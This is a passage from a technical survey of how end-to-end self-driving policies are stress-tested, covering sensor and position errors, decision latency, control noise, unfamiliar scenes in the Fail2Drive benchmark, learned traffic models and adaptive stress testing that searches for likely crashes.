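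The errors in the successful attacks were no larger than DETR3D's real errors on the same recordings, so each error is plausible by itself. But the search chose which errors to combine, and those combinations may rarely occur in traffic, so the chance of a collision there could be far lower than 6.20%. The test was also open-loop. In a moving car, the next detections might correct the plan before the car had followed much of it.

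The method is narrower than its name suggests because it changes only lists of objects. The stages of an end-to-end policy such as UniAD also exchange internal features that are not in these lists. Hanselmann and colleagues leave changing those features for future work.

### Errors in the car's own position

A policy also relies on an estimate of the car's position and heading. Fang and colleagues, who tested adaptation to noisy images, also added errors to this estimate. For UniAD, the typical errors range from 0.2 m and 0.5° at the lowest of five severity levels to 4 m and 10° at the highest.

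A heading error matters more for distant points. If a policy uses its heading to match earlier observations with current ones, an error of 0.5° shifts a point that is 30 m ahead sideways by about 26 cm. An error of 10° shifts it by 5.2 m, which is more than the width of a lane.

Fang and colleagues left the camera calibration and the path used for scoring unchanged, so the position errors affected only what the policy received. The errors reached UniAD with the vehicle's motion data and SparseDrive through the conversion from lidar to map coordinates. If one policy loses less accuracy than another at the same error level, it may simply make less use of the position estimate.

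### Late decisions

Bench2Drive normally pauses the simulated world while a policy computes. In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed that pause to measure the effect of delay. Their policy, also called SWIFT, has a large network that updates its representation of the scene about once a second and a small one that plans every 0.1 seconds using current images.

In the delay test, the simulated car keeps moving with its old throttle, brake and steering settings while the policy processes an image. The new command takes effect when the delay ends, and the policy receives its next image only then. The policy drove all 220 Bench2Drive routes three times at each delay.

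| Delay | Driving score | Success rate | Successful runs out of 660 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms (standard test) | 80.30 | 56.36% | 372 |
| 100 ms | 75.62 | 52.12% | 344 |
| 500 ms | 50.24 | 16.67% | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.32 | 0.91% | 6 |

The delay in this test also sets the time between decisions. At 100 ms, SWIFT still decides ten times a second, as in the standard test, so the loss of 4.7 points comes only from commands arriving late. At 1,000 ms, it decides once a second, and each command stays in force for another second after it arrives. By the end of that second, the car is acting on an image two seconds old and, at 10 m/s, has travelled 20 m since the image was taken.

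Another of the team's experiments helps separate these effects. They cut off the current images, leaving SWIFT with visual information 1.0–1.9 seconds old, but it still made decisions ten times a second using up-to-date information about its own motion. The driving score fell by 10.8 points, compared with 69 points for the 1,000 ms delay. Old images did cause harm, since success on emergency-braking routes fell from 88% to 62%, but they cannot explain the whole 69-point drop. SWIFT may also be unusually tolerant of old images because its large network was trained to anticipate the next two seconds.

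Holding the pedals and steering fixed between updates probably accounts for much of the rest. *Beyond Planning* (2026) tested DIVA, a system with a control stage that runs in under half a millisecond. The driving score barely changed when perception ran less often but this stage kept updating the commands, but driving collapsed at five perception updates a second when the same network held each command until the next update. A delay test therefore needs to specify whether a controller keeps following the last plan while the policy computes.

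The driving score can also hide the effect of slow decisions. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), the same trained policy drove in a CARLA town with 10 and then 20 control updates a second. The faster rate raised route completion from 82.1% to 94.0% and cut departures from the route from 11.3 to 4.3 per kilometre. But the car drove further and had more chances to commit infractions, so its penalty factor worsened from 0.45 to 0.37. The change in the overall driving score was within the normal variation between runs.

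### Delay, speed and dropped frames

Other policies fail at much shorter delays than SWIFT does. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), cars completed 92–100% of routes with delays of up to 100 ms and 0–8% at 200 ms. The tests used different policies and routes, so the results do not conflict, but they show that no single safe delay limit applies to all of them.

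Speed is one reason. While it waits for a new command, a car covers a distance of

distance = speed × delay

A car moving at 10 m/s travels 3 m during a 300 ms delay. The miniature car in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) drives at 0.15 m/s, so it travels 4.5 cm in that time. The paper therefore warns that its results apply only at that speed.

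*Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving* (2023) measured the fastest pace that a policy could sustain at each delay. The experimenters raised the vehicle's speed over many laps until it crashed regularly, then slowed it slightly and timed about 25 laps. This measurement is more informative than a pass or fail at one speed.

Delays also vary from frame to frame. If a policy is still processing one image when the next arrives, the system may drop the new one. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) tested UniAD at the same number of frames per second with steady computing times and with its real, uneven ones. The driving score was clearly lower with the uneven times. UniAD occasionally takes far longer than usual to process a frame, and an average frame rate does not show this. A test with constant delay can therefore miss a crash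 caused by one slow frame just as a pedestrian steps out.

### Why inference time understates the delay in a car

Papers often report inference time, which covers only the network's own calculation. In a car, the delay starts when the camera captures an image and ends when the vehicle responds. It therefore also includes transferring and preparing the images before the calculation, sending the plan to the controller afterwards, and the reaction time of the steering, brakes or motor.

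*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured part of this difference on a test track with DriveVA, a large driving model. DriveVA's inference time was within the 1.2-second limit the experimenters had set, but every plan exceeded the limit once they included the steps before and after inference. The median total time over 622 plans was 1.50 seconds. At 10 m/s, a car travels 3 m in the extra 0.3 seconds. Inference time alone can therefore show that a model is too slow, but not that it is fast enough.

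Even the 1.50 seconds covers only the time until the computer publishes the plan, not the time the car takes to carry it out. *DrivingBench* (2026), in which general-purpose AI models drive a real Toyota Corolla, shows how long steering can take. The car's power steering turns the wheels only once the car is rolling. From a standstill, the wheels needed a median of 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a steering change, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving. A model that stopped the car to plan before each turn therefore made the steering slower.

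SWIFT's reported decision time of 109.9 ms also leaves out the delays from the camera and the vehicle's response. Wang and colleagues measured it on data-centre processors, from the transfer of the images to the processor until the plan came back. The driving score at 100 ms is therefore probably better than SWIFT would achieve in a car with the same processors.

### Errors in carrying out commands

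A car may also respond inaccurately because of a misaligned wheel, a crosswind or a poor model of its own brakes. Some of these errors are constant, and *Beyond Planning* tested one by adding a fixed bias to the steering on a left turn at night. A version of DIVA with a standard controller, which did not estimate the bias, collided about six seconds into the run. The full system estimates the bias as it drives and steers to counteract it.

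Other errors change over time. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners in nuPlan with a "drift" track, which adds two kinds of noise to the planner's acceleration and steering-rate commands. The noise is either independent, with a new random value at each step, or time-correlated, keeping part of its previous value so that an error to the left is usually followed by another to the left.

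Suppose that each error has a typical size s and keeps a share ρ of the one before. If nothing corrects the errors, then over many steps n their sum has a typical size of about

s × √n × √((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

The last factor is 1 for independent noise (ρ = 0) and 3 for ρ = 0.8. Correlated errors cancel out less because they keep the same direction for several steps.

The correlated noise in the benchmark follows a standard model called an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process:

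next error = error − θ × error × Δt + σ × √Δt × ε

Here Δt is the time step, ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. With θ = 2 per second, an error fades over about half a second. With steps of 0.1 seconds, each error keeps 80% of the previous one, so ρ = 0.8.

At the highest of three noise levels, the steering σ is 0.3, measured in radians per second for the independent noise. Independent noise turns the wheels about 1.7° too far one way or the other in each step, and after two seconds without correction the typical error in the wheel angle is 7.7°. Correlated noise with the same σ causes an error about half as large in each step, 0.9°, but it adds up to about 11° over the same two seconds. The formula gives 12° because it is exact only for long runs. Canevaro and colleagues chose equal values of σ to make the two kinds of noise directly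 comparable. Since the correlated errors are smaller at each step, the comparison understates the harm from correlation.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning under stress

The benchmark's other track tests planners in unfamiliar cities. Canevaro and colleagues converted drone recordings of traffic into 1,182 nuPlan scenes, 1,002 from four German cities and 180 from San Francisco. In each scene, the planner drives one of the recorded cars for 15 seconds. The scenes contain many more pedestrians and cyclists than ordinary nuPlan scenes. A drone also records people whom a parked lorry would hide from a car's sensors. In scenes recorded from a car, those people are missing, so a planner that leaves the recorded path can drive through a spot where somebody was standing.

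The team tested five planners designed for nuPlan, without training them further on the new cities. PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner learned by imitating human drivers, and PLUTO also has hand-written rules that refine its plans. PDM-Closed consists entirely of rules. CaRL learned through reinforcement learning, practising in a simulator and receiving rewards for progress, safety and comfort. The table gives scores out of 100 with replayed traffic. The noise columns show scores on ordinary nuPlan scenes at the highest noise level.

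| Planner | nuPlan, no noise | New cities, no noise | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 48.07 | 76.46 | 70.45 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 34.00 | 51.97 | 42.69 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 36.74 | 67.87 | 63.39 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 37.49 | 63.40 | 52.90 |
| CaRL | 93.87 | 72.57 | 88.40 | 87.08 |

Four of the planners scored within about four points of each other on ordinary scenes, but their scores diverged under noise. Correlated noise lowered PlanTF's score by 42 points and CaRL's by 7. In one scene, Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed centred. Training the imitation planners to recover from shifted positions was not enough to prevent these failures.

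Every planner scored lower under correlated noise than under independent noise. The difference is clearest for PlanTF. Diffusion Planner's scores varied by about 7.5 points across the three repetitions, so the size of its difference is uncertain, and CaRL's difference of 1.3 points could be chance. The noise averages to zero and changes direction within seconds, so it does not represent a lasting fault such as the steering bias in *Beyond Planning*.

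In the new cities, CaRL led the next-best planner by 24.5 points. Canevaro and colleagues say that imitation planners tended to fail in dangerous ways and the rule-based planner in cautious ones. But their detailed results suggest that the imitation planners' biggest problem, like the rule-based planner's, was a lack of progress. CaRL and PDM-Closed both avoided causing a collision in 89.25% of scenes and PLUTO in 88.98%. Only Diffusion Planner was much worse, at 78.93%. CaRL covered 83% of the human driver's distance, compared with 50% for PDM-Closed and 36–49% for the imitation planners.

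CaRL's lead also depended on how the simulated traffic behaved. When other vehicles reacted to the test car, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.74 to 63.03, close to CaRL's 70.27. In this setting, CaRL caused collisions in about 16% of scenes and PLUTO in 11%.

The team loosened nuPlan's limits for the new cities because the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the standard ones. Under the looser limits, the drivers scored 90.71. A planner can leave the drivable area by up to 3 m, instead of 0.3 m, before it counts as a violation. The 3 m limit makes sense for streets that cars share with pedestrians, but it also means that the planners' high scores for staying on the road are not very informative.

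The results are good evidence that CaRL copes better with noise than the other four planners, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning in general makes planners cope better. CaRL is the only reinforcement learning planner in the test. Its rewards closely match what the benchmark scores, and it trained with both replayed and reactive traffic. Canevaro and colleagues say they cannot yet separate the effects of the rewards, the closed-loop training and the policy's flexibility.

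They also combined the two tracks by adding noise in the new cities. They conclude that noise compounds the difficulty of an unfamiliar city, but it lowered the planners' scores less there than on ordinary scenes, even in proportion to their starting scores. Under the strongest correlated noise, PlanTF lost 11 points in the new cities, or 32% of its score, compared with 42 points, or 49%, on ordinary scenes. A likely reason is that a serious violation reduces a scene's score to zero, so noise can't lower the score on a scene the planner already fails without it.

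## Unfamiliar road users, obstacles and traffic behaviour

Even with clean sensor data and accurate controls, a car can meet something missing from the policy's training, such as a deer on the road or hay bales across both lanes. Canevaro and colleagues tested unfamiliar surroundings by moving planners to new cities. Testers can also keep the location the same and change what is in it. Some use a program to search for dangerous traffic, but in the tests below, designers chose the changes.

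### Seventeen kinds of unfamiliar scene

Ordinary CARLA benchmarks test little of how a policy handles unfamiliar scenes, because they reuse objects and layouts from the training data. For example, CARLA's standard parked-car event always puts the car in the same position. A policy can pass by recognising that arrangement, even if it can't generally tell which parts of the road are free.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) introduced a benchmark of 200 routes, averaging 219 m, in a large CARLA town. It includes 17 classes of scene that standard CARLA lacks. Its version of the simulator adds 17 animals, four large walls and five altered stop signs. Entrants must not train on the new routes, scenes or objects.

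| Correct response | Scene classes |
|---|---|
| Steer around something | Oddly parked vehicle; construction site with parts missing or replaced; unfamiliar obstacle |
| Slow down or stop | Partly covered stop sign; car ahead braking without brake lights; ordinary car taking the right of way; animal crossing; pedestrian stepping out from behind an unfamiliar object |
| Do something rarely or never seen in training | Pedestrian crossing beside a construction site; pedestrians walking in the lane; fully blocked road; wall across the road |
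| Drive on as normal | Construction site beside the road; construction site in the opposite lane; printed picture of a child or a red light; object that leaves enough room to pass; crowd on the pavement |

### What a pair of routes isolates

The 200 routes form 100 pairs. The routes in each pair share the same location, destination and traffic settings, but only one contains the unfamiliar element. In one pair, a pedestrian crosses the road on the first route and an animal on the second. If a policy brakes for the pedestrian but hits the animal, the tester can rule out any bend in the road, the speed limit and the other traffic as causes.

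For the wall, the blocked road and the pedestrians walking in the lane, the ordinary route is the same road with nothing in the way, so the drop in score includes any difficulty the event would cause even for a policy trained on it. The animal pairs measure the effect of unfamiliarity more precisely because they change only what is crossing.

A hand-built scene may also be impossible to pass, for example if an obstacle leaves too little room or the scoring rule penalises the only safe manoeuvre. To check for this, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended a rule-based driving program that reads every object's true position from the simulator. It succeeded on 97.0% of the ordinary routes and 95.3% of the changed ones, so impossible routes can explain few of the policies' failures. The check does not show that a camera could detect every obstacle in time, because the program does not rely on one.

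### How much success rates fell

The team ran seven learned policies three times each.

| Policy | Success, ordinary routes | Success, changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

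The average success rate fell from 63% to 48%, with an average relative fall of 22.8%. Driving scores fell by only about 9%, partly because a car that hits one vehicle and then finishes its route still scores 60.

PlanT 2.0 had the largest fall even though it receives true object positions instead of camera images, so better perception alone would not solve the problem.

To compare types of scene, the team combined the driving score and success rate into their harmonic mean:

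combined score = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

For the four strongest policies (the last four in the table), this score fell by an average of 53.6% on scenes that needed new behaviour, 33.6% when the car had to steer around something, 7.2% when it had to slow down or stop, and about 4% when the right response was to drive on. The drop for new behaviour comes partly from the pairing, since three of its four classes compare a difficult event with an empty road.

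Percentage changes can be misleading for the weaker policies. UniAD's combined score on the steering scenes rose by 84% when the scenes became unfamiliar, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

### Walls, blocked roads and missing cones

In the wall scenes, a large wall blocks the road, and in four of the five cases it carries a full-size photograph of a road. The car should stop and wait 60 seconds, after which the simulator removes the wall. The four strongest policies had combined scores of about 100 on the empty road and 0 with the wall, failing every run. SimLingo planned a path along the photographed road and reported a vehicle that was part of the picture. TransFuser++ did not react to the wall either, although it has a lidar, which can detect the wall regardless of the photograph.

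The photograph only partly explains the failures, since PlanT 2.0 takes no images and the policies also failed at the plain brick wall. In one run, SimLingo reacted to the wall but crashed while trying to change lanes around it.

Results on fully blocked roads suggest the same gap in training. In these scenes, trucks, vans or hay bales block every lane, whereas the obstacles in the training data always leave a way past. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its path but still planned to drive on at full speed. Its combined score on these scenes fell by 27%, and PlanT 2.0's fell by 70%.

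Some of the policies depend on particular cues at construction sites. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 on the standard site and 0 when the designers removed the cones but left the large warning sign in the lane. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone would usually be. TransFuser++ depended on the warning sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. These results come from very few routes, since 100 pairs across 17 classes is about six per class.

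Animals caused fewer problems overall, but their shape affected the results. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD responded correctly more often to deer and zebras, whose upright legs look a little like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles.

A run can fail for a different reason than the recorded infraction suggests. When stop signs were covered, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs. It recognised the signs but stopped too far before the line, which CARLA also counts as a stop-sign infraction.

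### Later results on Fail2Drive

By November 2026, scores on the changed routes had risen considerably, partly because of better policies and partly because of software that supervises a policy while it drives.

*AutoAgent0* (October 2026) describes a supervisor that checks each planned path against a separate set of object detections. If the supervisor rejects every path, a vision-language model chooses another manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing on one side, and a rule-based program checks that manoeuvre before the car carries it out.

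*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a policy with conventional planners for tasks such as merging or passing an obstacle. A vision-language model identifies the task, and a planner can then take over speed, steering or both. The obstacle planner uses the measured size and position of whatever is in the lane, so it does not need prior examples of that object.

| System | Success, ordinary routes | Success, changed routes | Relative fall |
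|---|---|---|---|
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 18% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21% |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3% | 85.3% | 10% |
| BridgeDrive with ROSE-Drive | 99.0% | 94.0% | 5% |
| SimLingo with ROSE-Drive | 95.0% | 89.0% | 6% |

Without a supervisor, BevAD, TFv6 and BridgeDrive all succeeded on more of the changed routes than any policy in the April test, but they still succeeded about a fifth less often in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones. This gap narrowed only when developers added explicit checks and planners.

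The ROSE-Drive scores in the table are not a clean test of unfamiliar scenes, because Huang and colleagues used 68 of the 200 routes to revise and recheck their system. AI coding agents studied records of the runs and rewrote the planners and coordination rules, though the networks' weights stayed the same.

Their results from before this tuning are better evidence. Across all 200 routes, the untuned system raised the success rate of the AutoMoT policy from 64.0% to 82.0%, and tuning raised it to 89.0%. SimLingo's success rate rose from 67.2% to 80.0% and then to 92.0%. About three-quarters of AutoMoT's gain and half of SimLingo's therefore came before any work on Fail2Drive. On the 132 routes the developers set aside, the tuned system raised AutoMoT's success rate from 68.9% to 94.7%, although those routes may contain the same kinds of event as the other 68.

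AutoAgent0 also used some routes for calibration, but reports a separate test on the 80 pairs it had not used. On these pairs, the supervisor raised SparseDriveV2's success rate on changed routes from 52.5% to 85.0%. In some cases where it prevented a collision, the car stopped and found no acceptable way forward. The supervisor's recovery decisions also take seconds, which could cancel much of the benefit in a moving car.

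### Replacing nuPlan's traffic model

Unfamiliar surroundings also include drivers who behave in unexpected ways. The distance-keeping rule for other vehicles in nuPlan's reactive tests is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the desired gap. The constant a is the maximum acceleration, and δ determines how sharply acceleration falls near the desired speed. When s shrinks to s*, the last term reaches 1 and the car can no longer accelerate.

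The only other vehicle in the formula is the one ahead, so an IDM car follows its lane, never swerves and does not give way to someone joining from the side. This makes the traffic predictable, and a planner may do well because it suits this one style of driving.

*nuPlan-R* uses a learned traffic model instead of IDM to control the cars that interact most with the test car. These cars then move more like recorded human drivers. The table shows scores on a set of difficult nuPlan scenes.

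| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Replay of the human's own drive | 68.80 | 85.85 |

PDM-Closed scored higher than both imitation planners in IDM traffic but lower than both in learned traffic. IDM traffic may penalise human-like driving, since even the recorded human drive (bottom row) scored only 68.80 in it, presumably because the IDM cars did not make room as the real drivers had. Learned traffic may in turn favour planners that imitate human driving, so neither ranking is neutral.

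### Aggressive and cautious drivers

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, May 2026) tested planners against a wider range of drivers. The tests ran in PufferDrive, a much faster simulator than nuPlan, using scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic.

To create different driving styles, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a single network that controlled every car in a scene. At the start of each training run, each car received ten random weights that set how much its reward depended on different aspects of driving. The network took these weights as input and learned a different style for each combination. After training, the researchers fixed the weights at three settings to produce aggressive, normal and cautious drivers.

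A run scored zero if the planner caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal. Otherwise, the score depended on comfort and lane keeping. The table gives scores out of 100 on 1,000 scenes chosen for their dense, interactive traffic.

| Planner | IDM | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious | Mixed | Replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 24.0 | 34.0 | 29.6 | 16.5 | 24.6 | 20.6 |
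| SMART (imitation) | 27.7 | 34.9 | 33.2 | 21.5 | 29.5 | 37.7 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 46.7 | 58.4 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 51.5 | 38.8 |
| PDM-Closed and PPO combined | 48.5 | 64.0 | 61.1 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 41.7 |

Compared with their scores among IDM cars, every planner scored higher among aggressive drivers and lower among cautious ones. Cautious drivers hesitate and block the road, and a planner that cannot get past them never reaches its goal. The simulator also removes cars that have reached their destinations, so fast, aggressive drivers may leave the scene sooner. A low score in this test therefore does not always mean that the traffic was more dangerous.

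PPO, SMART and PDM-Closed ranked in that order against all eight kinds of traffic that the team tried, though their scores varied with the driver model. The ranking changed on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, where PDM-Closed beat PPO against every kind of traffic.

PPO's collisions are the clearest evidence that a planner can adapt too closely to one driving style. PPO learned by driving among copies of itself, and in the interactive scenes it almost never caused a collision with them. With IDM cars, its collision rate was about ten times as high, and further training with copies did not steadily reduce that rate over 100 billion steps, counted across all the simulated cars.

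Distelzweig and colleagues also ran planners on interPlan, which adds hand-made unusual scenes to nuPlan but keeps the IDM traffic. Even with this cooperative traffic, PDM-Closed scored 42 on interPlan, compared with 92 on a standard set of nuPlan scenes, and Diffusion Planner scored 26, compared with 83.

### When two changes happen together

Several conditions often change at once on a real road. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) varied the type of road, season, weather, time of day and kind of road user. They used VISTA, a simulator that redraws recorded camera images as the car leaves its recorded path. Each run lasted under seven seconds, and the car succeeded if it reached the end without a failure such as leaving the road. The table shows how much single changes reduced success, averaged across policies.

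| Change | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Countryside to city | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry weather to rain | 6.9% |

The policies behind these averages differed widely. A network trained only on the driving recordings fell from 100% success to 63% with one change, 56% with two and 49% with three. Policies that used image features from large pretrained vision models stayed above 80% throughout. The best of these models, BLIP-2, took 2.4 seconds per image, which is far too slow for driving, but CLIP, a much faster model, came within about two percentage points of its average success rate.

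Losses from two changes do not simply add up. The BLIP-2 policy, trained on dry summer days in the countryside, succeeded in every run under those conditions. Its success rate was 60.6% in the city by day, a loss of 39.4 points, and 92.1% in the countryside at night, a loss of 7.9 points. If the losses added, the city at night would cost 47.3 points and leave a success rate of 52.7%. The measured rate was 84.8%, a loss of only 15.2 points. The difference is the interaction between the two changes:

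interaction = loss from both − (loss from city + loss from night)
= 15.2 − (39.4 + 7.9) = −32.1 points

A negative interaction means that the two changes together did less harm than the sum of their separate losses. The policy even did better in the city at night than by day. Multiplying the two success rates instead of adding the losses gives 55.8%, which is almost as far from the measured result as the sum is.

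Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make edges easier to see, but this cannot explain why rain also raised the same policy's success in the city by day, from 60.6% to 80.7%. VISTA builds its scenes from real recordings, so the dry daytime scenes may come from a harder street. With 100 runs per condition, chance is an unlikely explanation, but adding more runs would not remove a difference between streets.

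Other combinations did more harm, such as going from spring to summer and from day to night together, which reduced success by 81%. That figure comes from policies trained on spring recordings, while most policies in the study were trained on summer ones, so subtracting the single-change averages from it would not reliably measure the interaction between the two changes.

Testers therefore cannot work out the effect of a combination from tests of each change alone, and there are many combinations. From one starting condition, the categories in this study allow 8 single changes, 24 pairs and 34 sets of three, although a few, such as snow in summer, make little sense. Testing the most common pairs on one simulated street, as Fail2Drive does for single changes, would separate the effect of the conditions from that of the road.

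## Automated search for situations in which a policy fails

Fail2Drive tests policies on unfamiliar scenes that people had to think of in advance. A search program looks for dangerous situations by itself. The program runs a simulator many times and uses earlier results to choose what to try next, such as a pedestrian who slows down or a sensor that reports the wrong distance.

### Why random tests rarely find failures

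The simplest automatic test draws traffic and sensor errors at random. If a policy fails in one run out of 10,000, a tester needs 10,000 runs on average to see one failure, and has a 37% chance of seeing none in that many. At a minute per run, 10,000 runs take about a week on one computer.

Failures are often rare because several things have to go wrong in a row. If a collision needs five events in sequence, each with a 10% chance, it happens in one run in 100,000. Random testing starts afresh after every run, even one that nearly ended in a crash. A search program can keep whatever made that run dangerous and build on it.

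### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. Engineers first used it in 2015 to test software that prevents aircraft collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) sets out the general method, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

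The method uses reinforcement learning, but the learner controls the car's surroundings and the driving system stays fixed. A run has four steps:

1. The simulator starts in a state s₀, which includes the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrians.
2. At each time step t, the search program chooses a disturbance xₜ. For Koren and colleagues, this was six numbers per pedestrian: acceleration in two directions, and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed in each direction.
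3. The car reacts to the faulty measurements, and the simulator works out the next state.
4. The program receives a reward. The run ends when the car fails or time runs out.

Almost any car can be made to crash if the program may do anything it likes. An oncoming driver can always swerve across the road at the last moment. Lee and colleagues therefore include a model of how probable each disturbance is, written p(xₜ | sₜ), and look for the failure with the highest overall probability:

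maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T−1 | s_T−1), provided that the final state s_T is a failure

The reward turns this goal into something the program can learn from step by step:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step before the end, which is lower for unlikely disturbances
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the distance by which the car missed

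The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the step rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of probabilities in the objective. The miss distance helps before any run has ended in a crash, because a miss by 1 m receives a higher reward than a miss by 3 m.

### A pedestrian-crossing example

Suppose a car will pass 1.5 m behind a pedestrian who keeps a steady pace. At each of four time steps, the pedestrian's speed changes by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 m/s. For simplicity, assume the car hits the pedestrian if they slow down by at least 0.4 m/s in total.

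For a normal distribution, a change of z standard deviations lowers the log probability by z²/2, leaving out a constant that is the same for every step. Koren and colleagues gave a collision a reward of 0 and a run without one −10,000, with a further −1,000 for each metre of the miss. With those end rewards, three possible runs score as follows:

| Pedestrian | Slowdown at each step (m/s) | Result | Total reward |
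|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a steady pace | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Miss by 1.5 m | −11,500 |
| Slows suddenly | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | Collision | −8 |
| Slows gradually | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Collision | −2 |

The gradual slowdown wins. It is about 400 times as likely as the sudden one (e⁶ ≈ 403).

The choice of penalty affects which failure the search favors. Koren and colleagues replaced the log probability with −log(1 + M), where M measures how far a disturbance is from the expected one, in standard deviations. Under that penalty, the sudden slowdown scores −1.6 and the gradual one −2.8, so the search would rank the sudden one higher. A later version of the method uses −M, which gives both a score of −4. A "most likely failure" from these programs is therefore only most likely according to the penalty, which may not match the probability model.

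### The first results on a car

Koren and colleagues tested a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, the distance-keeping rule that nuPlan uses for traffic, rather than a learned policy. They changed it to stop for pedestrians in the road, but it ignored anyone still on the pavement. Their experiment provides evidence about the search method but little evidence about learned driving.

Monte Carlo tree search looks for failures by building a tree of possible disturbance sequences and spending more time on the promising branches. Deep reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. In one comparison, both methods found collisions in all three scenes, and deep reinforcement learning found collisions with smaller penalties.

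The paper also reports that the neural network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as the tree search, but its figures support this in only two of the three scenes. In the other scene, the network needed 800,000 steps and the tree search 1.85 million. The tree search figures are averages for one run multiplied by 100, to allow for repeating the search until the result is trustworthy. A single tree search in that scene took about 18,500 steps on average to find its first collision, far fewer than the network needed in total.

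### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Koren and colleagues' search counted every collision as a success, regardless of who caused it. In two of the three scenes, they blamed the pedestrian for the collision, so those crashes give an engineer nothing to fix.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) changed what counts as a failure. It used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules about safe distances and braking, to label each of the car's actions as proper or improper. The search earned the full reward for a collision only if the share of improper actions was above a chosen threshold.

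With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most of the recorded collisions. With the new reward, it drove improperly at some point in all of them, and for more than a quarter of the time in most. In one example, sensor noise led the car to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping. The printed formula gives a lower reward to unsuccessful runs with more improper driving, which is the opposite of what the text describes and is probably a sign error.

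Another way to recognise an unavoidable crash is to test a second driver in the same situation. Lee and colleagues built this into the search by running two simulators side by side and rewarding disturbances that made one system fail and not the other. If the second system succeeds, the failure could have been avoided. The check also discards situations in which both drivers fail but a better one could have succeeded.

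Unavoidable crashes are not valid tests of a policy, but testers should keep them when estimating how many people a fleet of cars would injure.

### Finding the same failure again and again

Once a search has found one good way to cause a crash, small variations on it earn nearly the same reward, so the reward does little to push the search toward other kinds of failure. Corso and colleagues showed this with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. In all 25 failures they asked for, the first car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked to within half a metre of it, which counted as a failure.

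To find more varied failures, the program gives each new failure a bonus that increases with its average distance from the best failures found so far. It measures the distance between two failures by dividing their paths into the same number of pieces, finding the centre of each piece, and averaging the distances between matching centres.

| Type of failure | Original reward | With bonus for difference |
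|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake enough for pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to first | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two real faults, although the pedestrian was still to blame for 15 of the 25 failures. Corso and colleagues tested the blame rule and the bonus separately and left combining them to future work. More recent tools also search for variety. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) presents one such tool, INDAGO-Nexus, which is designed to optimise both the chance of failure and the diversity of the tests.

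### Estimating how often failures happen

A tester can't estimate the accident rate from a crash found by a search, just as they can't from one caused by a deliberate attack. In the crossing example, the gradual slowdown is one of many paths that end in a collision. Together, those paths make up 2.3% of random runs, a figure the tester could not work out from the best path alone.

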